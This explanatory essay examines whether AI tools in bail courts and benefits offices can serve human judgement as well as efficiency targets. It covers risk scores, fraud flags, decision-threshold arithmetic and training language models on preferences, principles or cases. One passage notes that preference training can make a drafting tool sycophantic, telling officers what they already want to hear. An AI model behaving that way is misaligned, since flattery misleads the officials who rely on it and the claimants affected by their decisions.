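# Whether AI-assisted decisions in courts, cities and other public bodies can be aligned with human judgement rather than only with efficiency targets

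## What public decision tools do, and what it means to align them with judgement

A public decision tool is software that a court, city department or welfare office uses to score, rank, flag or draft something when making a decision about a person. Public bodies usually justify these tools by efficiency targets, which are countable measures of output, speed, cost or accuracy, such as time saved, cases cleared or errors caught. But a court exists to do justice in the case before it, and a benefits office exists to support people who are entitled to benefits. Both purposes call for judgement, which means weighing the reasons in a particular case that no rule or measure fully settles, deciding it, and answering for the result. The question is whether software can serve these purposes as well as help meet the targets.

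In June 2022 researchers sat in on bond hearings in four Illinois counties, where judges set the terms on which people just arrested could leave jail before trial. *Some Observations*, by Stemen and Griffin, reports that the hearings lasted between four and six minutes. Depending on the county, judges announced between 49% and 88% of their decisions without giving a reason. When judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, did mention facts about the defendant, they most often mentioned parole or probation status and the risk score, a number estimating how likely a person is to miss court or face a new arrest. A judge might treat the same score as one piece of information to weigh with the rest, or as a substitute for the weighing that a five-minute hearing does not allow.

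### Four kinds of tool

The best-studied tools are risk scores, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the most widely used. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, written for US courts considering the PSA, lists its nine factors: age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record, such as a pending charge or a missed court date in the past two years. Staff look these up, and software adds the points to produce a score from 1 to 6 for failing to appear in court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a further formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge can override the recommendation.

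The scores carry information about who will come to court. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) found that among 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico, 90% of people with the lowest score for non-appearance came to court, compared with 63.3% at score 4 and 48.5% at score 6, the worst category.

A fraud flag applies the same idea to applications for money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people who cannot cover their bills before their first payment of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the tool, describes its output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a set level go for review to a member of staff, who approves or declines the payment, according to the legal magazine Counsel. The department does not tell staff the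 score or that the model picked the request, and it mixes in a control group of other requests. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, the department said it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Amsterdam piloted a comparable tool, Smart Check, on welfare applications.

Inspection lists rank premises, households or files so that limited staff can start with those most likely to be in breach or in error. The DWP is testing a model that helps choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff will re-examine, according to the IBTimes UK news report *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says only 21% of these reviews find a payment error. This suggests that a better list could spare claimants unnecessary reviews, and that a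 poor one would burden them with more.

Language models are the newest of these tools. *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (Mystal, 2026), a hostile account, describes American judges asking Anthropic's model Claude how to read the wording of a statute, and the use of ChatGPT to draft rulings in Argentina. Researchers have also tried out an assistant called JudgeGPT with judges in Pakistan. A draft ruling differs from a score or flag because it already contains reasons, whereas a score forecasts one event and leaves the rest of the decision open.

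### The parts of an assisted decision

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk assessment in criminal courts, offer a simple way to take such a decision apart. Let $Y$ be the outcome that matters for the forecast, such as whether the defendant fails to appear. The machine's prediction depends only on recorded facts $X$:

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$$

The judge has those facts too, along with unrecorded ones, $U$, and is also open to noise, $\varepsilon$, meaning cues that catch the eye and predict little or nothing:

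$$\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

Then comes the decision itself, $D$. It may draw on both predictions, and also on aims that are not predictions at all.

Suppose a 23-year-old woman is arrested for shoplifting and missed a court date last year. Her age, the charge and the missed date are in $X$. Her lawyer explains that she was in hospital that day, which no database records, so it belongs to $U$. She also slouches and mumbles, and the judge has been hearing cases since eight. These belong to $\varepsilon$. A judge who releases her against the recommendation may be acting on the hospital explanation or may simply like her looks. The court record would be the same in either case, and much of the dispute about overrides stems from this ambiguity.

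Both ingredients are real. Ludwig and Mullainathan, two economists who helped to build a bail tool for New York City, cite in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) a finding that Louisiana judges give sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team suffers an upset loss. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues looked for bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, that no good simple model of the same magistrate could reproduce. Such decisions made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every one to a data error, to charges outside the county, or to details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. This suggests that much of what looks like caprice in the data may be $U$.

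Courts adopt these tools because they believe the machine's prediction, $\hat{Y}_M$, is closer to the actual outcome, $Y$, than the human's prediction, $\hat{Y}_H$. Even if it is, four difficulties remain in getting from a good prediction to a good decision.

A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of the thing that matters. A bail judge cares about crime, but Severson and colleagues, like most people who test these tools, count new arrests and charges. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and the number of arrests depends partly on where the police spend their time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing. But a missed court date is recorded the same way whether the defendant fled the state or missed a bus.

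The threshold is the score above which a case gets different treatment. No amount of data can fix it, because it depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the only choice is release or detention. Write $p$ for the chance that the defendant will miss court, $M$ for the cost of releasing someone who then does, and $H$ for the cost of jailing someone who would have come. Detention has the lower expected cost when $pM > (1-p)H$, or

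$$p > \frac{H}{H+M}$$

If a missed court date and a needless detention are equally bad, the line falls at 50%. In the New Mexico figures, only the 710 people at score 6 are above it, and those at score 5 are exactly on it. If a missed date is twice as bad, the line drops to 33%, which brings in scores 4 and 5 and raises the number to 2,914. If it is three times as bad, the number is 4,927, or 45% of the sample. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, and only the weighting of the errors differs. Early results from the Dane County trial, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also depended on this weighting. The judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations unless a missed date or new crime counted as much worse than needless harshness.

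An omitted payoff is something that the decision-maker rightly cares about but the tool's objective leaves out. Ludwig and Mullainathan think the danger is smaller at bail than at sentencing, because the law generally directs bail judges to consider flight and public safety, while a sentence must also reflect culpability, remorse and what the crime deserves. Even at bail, though, the woman in the example may lose her job after three days in jail, and a non-appearance score doesn't account for that. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on how such tools go wrong, notes that researchers use "omitted payoffs" both for measurement gaps, which belong to the proxy problem, and for concerns beyond risk. The two need different remedies, since a perfect record of every crime would remove the need for a proxy but the tool would still ignore the lost job.

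Selective labels are the last of the four, and they arise because nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have come to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that money bail complicates the gap, because release depends on both the judge's order and the person's ability to pay. The builders of the PSA started from 1.5 million cases and could use about half. In the others, according to APPR, the defendants had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The behaviour of released people with the same score cannot fill the gap. If judges jail people because of $U$, the people they release differ from the people they hold in ways that the score misses. Economists have partly overcome this problem by comparing judges of different leniency, notably in a study of New York bail decisions.

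### Agreeing with officials and serving the purpose

"Aligned with human judgement" can mean that a tool's output matches what officials decide. It can also mean that the tool helps to achieve the purposes for which the law gives those officials power. People easily confuse the two, partly because anyone with a court's records can measure how often the output matches officials' decisions.

Agreement with officials is an awkward standard, though, because officials disagree with one another. In the Harris County data, which cover more than 22,000 cases and 21 magistrates, Manchanda and colleagues matched similar defendants and found that the same magistrate treated them alike 76% of the time. Two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger, so a tool could hardly agree with both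 of them in those cases.

The gap is plainer when the human decisions are biased. A magistrate might demand cash bail from Black defendants but release white defendants who pose the same risk. A model that copied this magistrate might match 95 of every 100 decisions by reproducing the double standard. A tool that held everyone to one standard would match fewer decisions but serve the hearing better. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe evidence of such bias from Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, who compared released defendants on the borderline between release and detention. The Black defendants had lower re-arrest rates than the white ones, as one would expect if judges had held them to a stricter standard for release. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending is even larger.

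Disagreement with officials is not a virtue in itself. The judge who believes the hospital story serves the purpose by departing from the recommendation. Override rates alone are therefore not evidence of good or bad judgement.

A tool's agreement with staff can also become the measure of its success without anyone noticing. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), treats a flag as correct when a member of staff goes on to refuse the payment. Its main claim, that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group, therefore compares two sets of staff decisions. The comparison is reasonable because staff do not know which requests the model chose, but a mistake that staff make consistently will count as a success in both groups. DWP has acknowledged that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share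 of advance requests is fraudulent, and infers the level from wider statistics, so it knows less about how often the model and staff are both right than about how often they agree.

### Efficiency as a means and as the whole objective

Speed matters to justice. The Bail Project's *Why people sit in jail for days before their first bail hearing* describes counties where people can wait weeks to see a judge for the first time. CUNY ISLG's *The Waiting Game* attributes persistently high jail numbers more to the length of each stay than to the number of people admitted. A tool that shortened those waits would directly serve a court's purpose. Sometimes the same tool both serves the public and saves staff time. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down. The National Audit Office's press release *DWP is innovating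 to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* gives the department's estimates of two benefits: 715 fewer cases a month falling into arrears, which is presumably the only one the families care about, and staff time savings equivalent to 49 full-time employees.

Problems start when a public body pursues only what it can count. Harris County's bail schedule, which tied release to ability to pay, was quick and consistent, but it kept large numbers of poor people in jail over misdemeanours until a court settlement changed the system in 2019. In Illinois, by contrast, detention hearings became less efficient, measured in cases per hour, after the state abolished cash bail and rewrote its detention rules in September 2023. Stemen and Griffin found that these hearings now had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes and always included reasons for the decision.

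So it matters which time a tool saves. Shortening the days someone spends in a cell before a hearing loses nothing useful, but cutting the minutes in which a lawyer explains about the hospital would keep $U$ out of the decision. Figures for money saved also fail to separate useful savings from harmful ones. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the advances model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. This is money not paid out, and the figure doesn't account for claimants whom staff refused by mistake.

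### Where the positions divide

Some people, including Ludwig and Mullainathan, would state an institution's aims as measurable targets and carefully build tools to meet them, because they think a badly built algorithm is easier to repair than a biased judge. Others would teach AI systems to judge from decided cases and stated principles, without reducing the purpose to a target. A third group holds that judgement cannot be an objective, so a system that optimises is not exercising judgement, however good its results. A fourth would leave judgement with officials and change the institution around the tool, including caseloads and the duty to give reasons, so that officials have the time and motive to exercise judgement.

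These camps disagree about values, but also about four questions that evidence and argument can address. Can a measurable target capture a public purpose, or does it always leave out something that matters? Can a machine learn judgement from past decisions and legal texts when the decisions conflict and some are unjust? When officials decide with a tool's advice, do they add judgement or mostly noise? Does pressure for speed and savings displace judgement even when the tool is sound and officials are free to ignore it?

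## The case for stating an institution's aims as measurable targets

Ludwig and Mullainathan, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have argued in several joint papers that well-built algorithms can make public decisions fairer as well as more accurate. On this view, a court or agency should write down the outcomes it wants and how much each one matters, then use software to pursue them. A written objective may be wrong, but outsiders can inspect it, dispute it and press for a change, which they can't do with a judge's unstated priorities. The record of unaided judges gives some reason to worry about those priorities.

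### Inconsistency, error and bias among judges

The outcome of a case depends a great deal on which judge hears it. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City, where courts assigned cases more or less at random, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. In a 1975 study of sentencing, Diamond and Zeisel quoted a judge who found it repugnant that punishment should depend so much on "the personality of the particular judge before whom the case happens to come".

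The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Sunstein, called this kind of variation noise. Their term is broader than the stray cues represented earlier by $\varepsilon$, because it also covers steady differences in severity between judges. It includes a pattern that averages hide, in which one judge is lenient with one type of defendant and harsh with another, while a colleague does the reverse. The two could release the same share of defendants overall, but whether a given defendant went free would still depend on which judge heard the case.

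Judges also forecast poorly. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Gottfredson compared these predictions with the defendants' records 20 years later and found a correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is weak partly because 20 years is a long time and a sentence can itself change what someone goes on to do. Other errors are harder to excuse. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges' decisions depended on the cases they had just heard, in a pattern that suggests the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a refusal is due after a run of approvals.

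Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect evidence that unaided judges often weigh very few particulars, although the usual defence of them is that they weigh many. In a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, judges said that they set bail by looking at the charge, the criminal record, employment and local ties, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Dhami and Ayton later gave magistrates hypothetical bail cases, and a rule using just two factors best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of the magistrates. Dhami then found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. This doesn't prove that the decisions were bad, because simple rules can be surprisingly accurate. Unexplained variation isn't always error either, since most of the odd-looking rulings in Harris County had reasons in the hearing record.

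Racial bias is the most serious accusation. Comparing release rates alone can't settle it, because the groups might differ in risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate each racial group's average risk of misconduct, which let them compare the treatment of equally risky people. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to judges treating equally risky defendants differently. This was partly racial bias and partly statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

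### The decision rule

Some of the difference between strict and lenient judges is not due to error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that two judges can agree about a defendant's risk and still decide differently, because one is more troubled than the other by crimes that released defendants commit. Advocates of a written objective want that preference stated openly, and the threshold formula given earlier shows where it enters the decision.

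That formula dealt only with missed court dates. Now let $p$ be the probability that a defendant, if released, will miss court or commit a new crime, and call either of these misconduct. With $L$ for the cost of misconduct on release and $W$ for the cost of detaining someone who would have done neither, detention is the cheaper choice when $pL > (1-p)W$, so the court should detain when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+L}$$

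$W$ covers many harms. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, an article on bail decisions, even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job and traumatise a family, and detention also makes conviction more likely. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, adds that people held before trial are more likely to plead guilty and, for several years afterwards, less likely to have work or receive social benefits. A court that counts only the time in a cell when it estimates $W$ will set its threshold much too low.

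Suppose a court correctly forecasts that, of 1,000 defendants, 500 have a 10% risk of misconduct, 300 a 30% risk and 200 a 60% risk. If misconduct is four times as bad as needless detention ($L = 4W$), the threshold is $1/5$, or 20%, so the court detains the 30% and 60% groups. It should expect 50 cases of misconduct among the 500 people it releases. Of those it detains, 210 of the 300 at 30% risk and 80 of the 200 at 60% would have behaved, so it holds 290 people needlessly.

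If the two errors are equally bad ($L = W$), the threshold rises to 0.5 and the court detains only the 200. Expected misconduct rises from 50 cases to 140, because the 300 people at 30% risk are now released and account for 90 more. Needless detentions fall to 80. Which policy is better depends on the weights. If misconduct is four times as bad as needless detention, the total harm is $490W$ under the stricter policy and $640W$ under the more lenient one. If the errors are equally bad, the totals are $340W$ and $220W$.

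A judge who has never thought about $W$ and $L$ still acts on some ratio between them. Detaining people at 30% risk makes sense only if $0.3L$ is greater than $0.7W$, which puts $L$ above 2.3 times $W$. Releasing people at 10% risk makes sense only if $L$ is below nine times $W$. A judge who does both has therefore given misconduct a weight between 2.3 and nine times $W$, without telling anyone. If the same judge also releases a man at 60% risk whose circumstances are no different, that decision makes sense only if $L$ is less than two-thirds of $W$. No pair of weights fits all three decisions, so the judge has misread someone's risk, or the decisions vary at random.

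Circumstances often do differ, though. Suppose that 100 of the 300 people at 30% risk are the only carers of a child or a disabled relative, and that the court regards jailing one of them needlessly as three times as bad. With $L = 4W$ for everyone, the threshold for carers is

$$\frac{3W}{3W+4W} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

The carers are below the threshold for detention, so the court releases them. It detains 400 people instead of 500. The number held needlessly falls from 290 to 220, but expected cases of misconduct rise from 50 to 80.

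| Weights | Threshold | Detained | Expected misconduct | Held needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 4W$ | 0.20 | 500 | 50 | 290 |
| $L = W$ | 0.50 | 200 | 140 | 80 |
| $L = 4W$, with $W$ tripled for 100 sole carers | 0.20; carers 0.43 | 400 | 80 | 220 |

The forecasts are identical in every row, so the court's judgement enters only through the weights. The weights don't need to be exact. Any multiple above about 1.7 would free these carers, so people who disagree over whether the harm is double or triple can still agree on the decision. But software can apply the special weight only if someone records who has care duties. A tool given only age, charge and criminal record will make the same recommendation for a carer at 30% risk as for everyone else at 30%. The judge will then have to notice that the defendant is a carer and override the recommendation.

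Anyone who compares judges with algorithms has to allow for weights like these. According to UChicago Crime Lab (2024), which helped to build New York's bail tool, a judge makes a systematic prediction mistake only when they misestimate the risk of groups of defendants. A judge who knowingly goes easier on people with unusual family circumstances has not made this kind of mistake. The distinction is hard to apply because researchers can't see the judge's preferences directly.

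### The New York bail study

In 2018 Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two co-authors published what became the standard evidence for this position. They trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court, the outcome state law told bail judges to focus on. Their method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the courts had followed the algorithm, which no court actually used.

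Selective labels were an obstacle, but the researchers noticed that they cause a problem only when an algorithm proposes to release someone whom a judge jailed. When it proposes to jail someone whom a judge released, the data already contain what that person did.

They combined this with the way New York courts assign cases, which gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved. They use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the 90 to jail, then compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the 80 released by strict judges. The caseloads were alike and the number in jail is now the same, so any difference comes from the choice of whom to jail.

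In the simulations, the algorithm chose better than the judges and could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. The two figures are the ends of a range, and a city would have to pick a point along it, which again means deciding the ratio of $L$ to $W$. The larger cuts in detention also depend on guesses about defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. The researchers ran several simulations for these defendants, each with a different assumption about how strongly unrecorded facts had influenced the judges' decisions.

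Most of the gain came from ranking defendants in a better order. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, the additional defendants whom strict judges jailed came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the top, and judges released people with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to jail low-risk people who faced a serious one. Sunstein has suggested that they give the current charge too much weight because it comes most easily to mind. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges at reducing crime. Such a model keeps a judge's usual way of weighing the facts but removes day-to-day variation, so its success is good evidence that much of this variation was noise.

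The judges might have been pursuing other aims, so the researchers checked whether the algorithm reduced missed court dates while increasing re-arrests, violence or racial disparities. It did better than the judges on all of these too. The gains also held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges wanted to spare people with jobs or spouses. Marital status is a crude sign of whether anyone depends on the defendant, so that check covers the sole carers in the example only indirectly.

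Ashesh Rambachan (2024) later narrowed this finding using the same data. He assumed less about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges, but the effect of replacing all their decisions was ambiguous and depended on how one values the different outcomes. This supports selective use of algorithms more than wholesale use. The gains also do not carry over to every tool with a risk score. In Dane County, as described earlier, the judge's own decisions beat the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations under many weightings of the errors.

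### Why tools fail in practice

Ludwig and Mullainathan criticise the tools that American courts and prisons use, citing a review of 19 instruments in correctional facilities that found their predictive power "moderate at best". They also report that some courts went back to their old pattern of decisions within a few years of adopting a tool, and that others never achieved the fall in detention that policymakers had wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common test of accuracy. Given one defendant who went on to commit misconduct and one who did not, such a tool rates the first as the higher risk about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

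Ludwig and Mullainathan blame this record on badly built tools. Builders ignore omitted payoffs and selective labels because nobody makes them deal with either. Many also assume that the best judge is the one who follows the tool most often, although a judge may know things that the tool doesn't. Judges also have their own preferences. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges who depart from a recommendation often do so because they give more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool does.

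Vendors sometimes sell tools that predict the wrong thing. Agencies often allocate places on social programmes by a person's predicted risk of crime, when they need to know how much the programme would help that person. Suppose a course would lower one man's risk of reoffending from 70% to 68% and another's from 40% to 20%. An agency that goes by risk scores would give the place to the first man, even though the course would lower the second man's risk by ten times as much. The agency usually can't tell that it has bought the wrong tool, because few tools are properly evaluated before use. Ludwig and Mullainathan contrast this with medicine, where American regulators require randomised trials before a new drug reaches patients.

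This defence risks being circular, because if every failure is blamed on bad construction, no failure can count against the method. So it matters whether the method's advocates can point to a well-built tool that worked. Ludwig and Mullainathan offer one their own colleagues helped build for New York City, which went into use in November 2019. The tool it replaced had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, while the new one recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5% respectively. City officials had set the new threshold themselves, using estimates of how far releases could rise without increasing missed court dates.

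The racial gap nearly disappeared in the recommendations, which is impressive, but a gap of three percentage points in favour of white defendants returned when judges made the actual decisions. A good deal of the increase in recommended releases also came from the city's choice of threshold, not just from better prediction. Still, the case shows that a city can choose its weights deliberately and see the consequences in advance, which it can't do with judges.

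### Adding aims to the objective

The argument for inspection depends on software always producing the same score from the same inputs, which lets an auditor change one detail in a defendant's file and run it again. Researchers have had to send out large numbers of fictitious job applications to detect bias in human employers, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that little changed in two decades even though the results were widely publicised. With Kleinberg and Sunstein, they argue that bias is easier to find and fix in an algorithm. This holds only if outsiders can examine the algorithm. The company behind COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, publishes limited documentation of how it works, and a defendant can hardly challenge a formula that the defence isn't allowed to see.

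Once an objective is public, people can argue over its terms. When Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, its legislature's main aim was to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice. They found that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people who were imprisoned would have behaved like released people with the same score. Even so, it makes the trade-off clear enough for voters to accept or reject.

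This is also the reply to critics who say that such tools can serve only efficiency. The decision rule above minimises the sum of two kinds of cost, and nothing limits the sum to two. Writing $p_i$, $L_i$ and $W_i$ for the risk and the costs in each person's case, a court could minimise

$$\sum_{\text{released}} p_i L_i \; + \sum_{\text{detained}} (1-p_i) W_i \; + \; \lambda G$$

where $G$ is the gap in release rates between racial groups and $\lambda$ is the weight that the court puts on closing it. Most builders have in effect set $\lambda$ to zero. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore treat algorithmic bias as largely a case of omitted payoffs: society cares about fairness as well as accuracy, and the builder optimised accuracy alone. They call adjustable weights of this kind "equity knobs". Someone still has to decide which gap to measure, since the common measures of fairness conflict with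 one another.

Measuring an aim may require information that the law bars a tool from using. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A tool without data on race must give four past arrests the same weight for every defendant, but with that data it can learn that four arrests of a minority resident carry about as much information as two arrests of a white one. Rules that forbid any use of race make sense for human officials, whose reasons nobody can check, but here they would preserve the effect of the false arrests.

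The same approach extends to welfare offices. Let $L$ be the harm from paying a fraudulent request for a benefit advance and $W$ the harm from delaying an honest one. If $L$ is four times $W$, staff should review requests with a fraud risk above 20%. If the office counts a delay that would leave a family without food as three times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold for that family rises to 43%. The office can also account for speed by adding a harm for each day that anyone waits. The estimated savings of £4.4 million from DWP's advances model are then only one term in the sum. The department could estimate another by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of refusals and count the claimants who should have received the money.

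## The case for teaching AI systems to judge from cases and principles

A weighted objective needs a number for every harm that matters, so someone has to think of each harm in advance. A new benefits officer instead learns by reading the rules, seeing how colleagues decided earlier claims and arguing with them about the hard ones. Some lawyers and AI researchers think software could learn in a similar way, so that an institution could use judgement without first reducing it to a measure.

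Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, bases this idea on a comparison between judges and language models. A judge with a new case looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it. A language model learns statistical patterns from a huge amount of text and extends them to answer a new prompt. Both the earlier decisions and the text may support several answers. A judge then chooses among them by appealing to justice, policy or principle, while AI developers use further training to steer the model towards the answers people want.

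No one can write instructions complete enough to replace this choice. Caputo, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, explains that people who write rules don't know every situation that will come up, and haven't decided what they would want in the ones they didn't foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers lorries, but its author may never have thought about mobility scooters.

An invented welfare case has the same difficulty. A claimant has 28 days to return a review form, and the office stops his benefit if the form is late without good cause, which the rules don't define. The form arrives on day 1. He goes into hospital for emergency surgery on day 10, comes home on day 26 and returns the form on day 33. He had nine days before he went in and two days at home, still weak, before the deadline.

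### Training on human preferences

The first method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model that can already write a plausible decision letter. For the late form it might produce three drafts. Draft A stops the benefit, draft B accepts the form, and draft C keeps the payments going while the office asks for the hospital's discharge letter. Experienced officers compare the drafts in pairs and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each draft a score $r$ that reproduces the officers' choices. The usual formula resembles the one behind chess ratings:

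$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 officers prefer B to A, and 60 of 100 prefer C to B. Scores of 0 for A, 1.39 for B and 1.79 for C fit these choices and imply that about 86 of 100 would prefer C to A. The developers then use this case and thousands of others to train the first model to write drafts that score highly.

Nobody has had to define good cause. The instructions given to the officers serve as statute, and their choices and the model's original training text serve as precedent, but nothing serves as a judge's stated reasons. One officer may have preferred B out of concern for a sick man, and another because A would probably lose on appeal. Suppose the next late form comes from a woman who spent the month with her mother in hospital. Whether the officers' preference should apply to her depends on their reasons for it, which the scores don't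 record.

Caputo adds that collecting enough comparisons to cover every new situation costs too much, and that the people who make the comparisons gain great power over how the system behaves. The training can also make a system sycophantic, and a sycophantic drafting tool would give officers the answers they already wanted.

### Training against written principles

Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, uses a second model to make many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make. This model ranks drafts against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A benefits office's list might include "do not penalise people for events outside their control" and "treat like cases alike". Under the first principle, the ranking model would probably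 put B and C above A. Its rankings would then train the drafting model as the officers' choices did.

Here the list of principles acts as the statute. The training text still serves as precedent, because the model learns what counts as "outside their control" from how people have used such words. The ranking model can now also write out how a principle led to a result. According to Caputo, models trained this way tend to explain why they refuse a request, whereas models trained on human preferences often just avoid the subject. A written explanation gives a claimant something to dispute, although it may not describe what actually produced the output.

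Principles are also easier to change and debate than thousands of separate choices. In one experiment, Anthropic gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people and reduced them to 75 principles, which overlapped by about half with the company's own list. But the majority decided which principles to include, so the system would apply them even to users who had rejected them.

The bigger difficulty is that principles can be vague. Anthropic's researchers also tried a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. It worked surprisingly well, and the resulting model detected harmfulness better than one trained on human preferences. But the researchers warned that they had left the system to interpret "good for humanity", and that its interpretation would come from the culture and period of its training text.

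"Treat like cases alike" has the same weakness. Suppose last month the office stopped the benefit of a woman who sent her form five days late because she was moving house. The principle doesn't settle whether her case is like the man's. If it is, this principle counts against him and the other counts in his favour. Caputo's remedy is to rank the principles, so that a few at a higher, truly constitutional level govern how the rest apply.

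### Deciding by analogy with past cases

A team at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, proposed starting from cases instead. The researchers took legal questions from an online forum and drafted several possible AI responses. They asked legal experts which response they preferred and what facts would have changed their minds. A language model then varied those facts to produce new versions of each case, and members of the public judged the responses. The result is a collection of decided cases that a model is meant to extend by analogy. The team had not yet trained a large language model with this method when Caputo, who has since worked with them, described it.

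For the late form, experts might say that their decision depends on how long the claimant had been home before the deadline. The software would generate versions of the case with 0, 2, 7 and 14 days at home, and a panel would decide each one. If the panel accepts the form at up to 7 days and refuses it at 14, the man's two days are well within the accepted range. In this method, the statute is the 28-day rule with its exception, the precedents are the stored cases, and the reasons are the facts that experts said would change their minds.

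Real cases differ in several ways at once, so the system needs a measure of overall similarity. Caputo suggests drawing on the psychologist Amos Tversky's mathematical work on similarity. In its simplest form, Tversky's measure adds the weights of the features that two cases share and subtracts the weights of those that only one has. Let $h$ be the weight of a hospital stay, $s$ the weight of being less than a week late, and $d$ the weight of being at home on the day of the deadline. The man's case has all three features.

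Suppose the store holds two cases. In one, the office accepted a form five days late from someone still in hospital at the deadline. In the other, it refused a form five days late from someone who had been at home throughout. The man's similarity to each is

$$\text{accepted: } h+s-d \qquad\qquad \text{refused: } s+d-h$$

His case is closer to the acceptance only if $h > d$, meaning the hospital stay matters more than his being home at the deadline. The officer faced that question to begin with. More precedents could help estimate the weights, but only if earlier officers weighed those facts correctly.

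### Fitting the past and justifying it

Legal theorists argued over this problem long before language models existed. Sunstein, whose later work with Kleinberg and others supports measurable targets, argued in the 1990s that lawyers reason mainly by analogy. He thought this was a virtue in a divided society, because people who disagree about fundamental theory can still agree on a result and on a modest reason for it. He called these "incompletely theorized agreements". One member of the panel might accept the late form because illness excuses delay, and another because cutting off a sick man costs the state more than it saves.

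Sunstein accepted that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so analogy depends on a view about which similarities matter. He later conceded that this view has to come from principles. In 2001 he gave this as a reason the AI of the time could not reason like a lawyer.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin began with the principles. His ideal judge first discards any interpretation that doesn't fit most of the important precedents, then chooses from the rest the one that shows the legal record in its best moral light. Suppose the office has accepted many late forms from people in hospital. Two rules fit that record: accept the form if the claimant was in hospital on the deadline, or accept it if the claimant could not reasonably have returned it in time. The second gives a better justification, because being unable to act excuses people wherever they are. It would also protect the man if he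 was too weak to deal with the form in his two days at home.

Caputo compares Dworkin's test of fit to a model's initial training on a mass of text, and the test of best light to the later training against principles. He would then use Sunstein's cases to make the principles more definite. Members of the public would choose principles, then decide test cases that software had generated to fall under them. Where people who had chosen different principles reached the same result, the system could build on that agreement.

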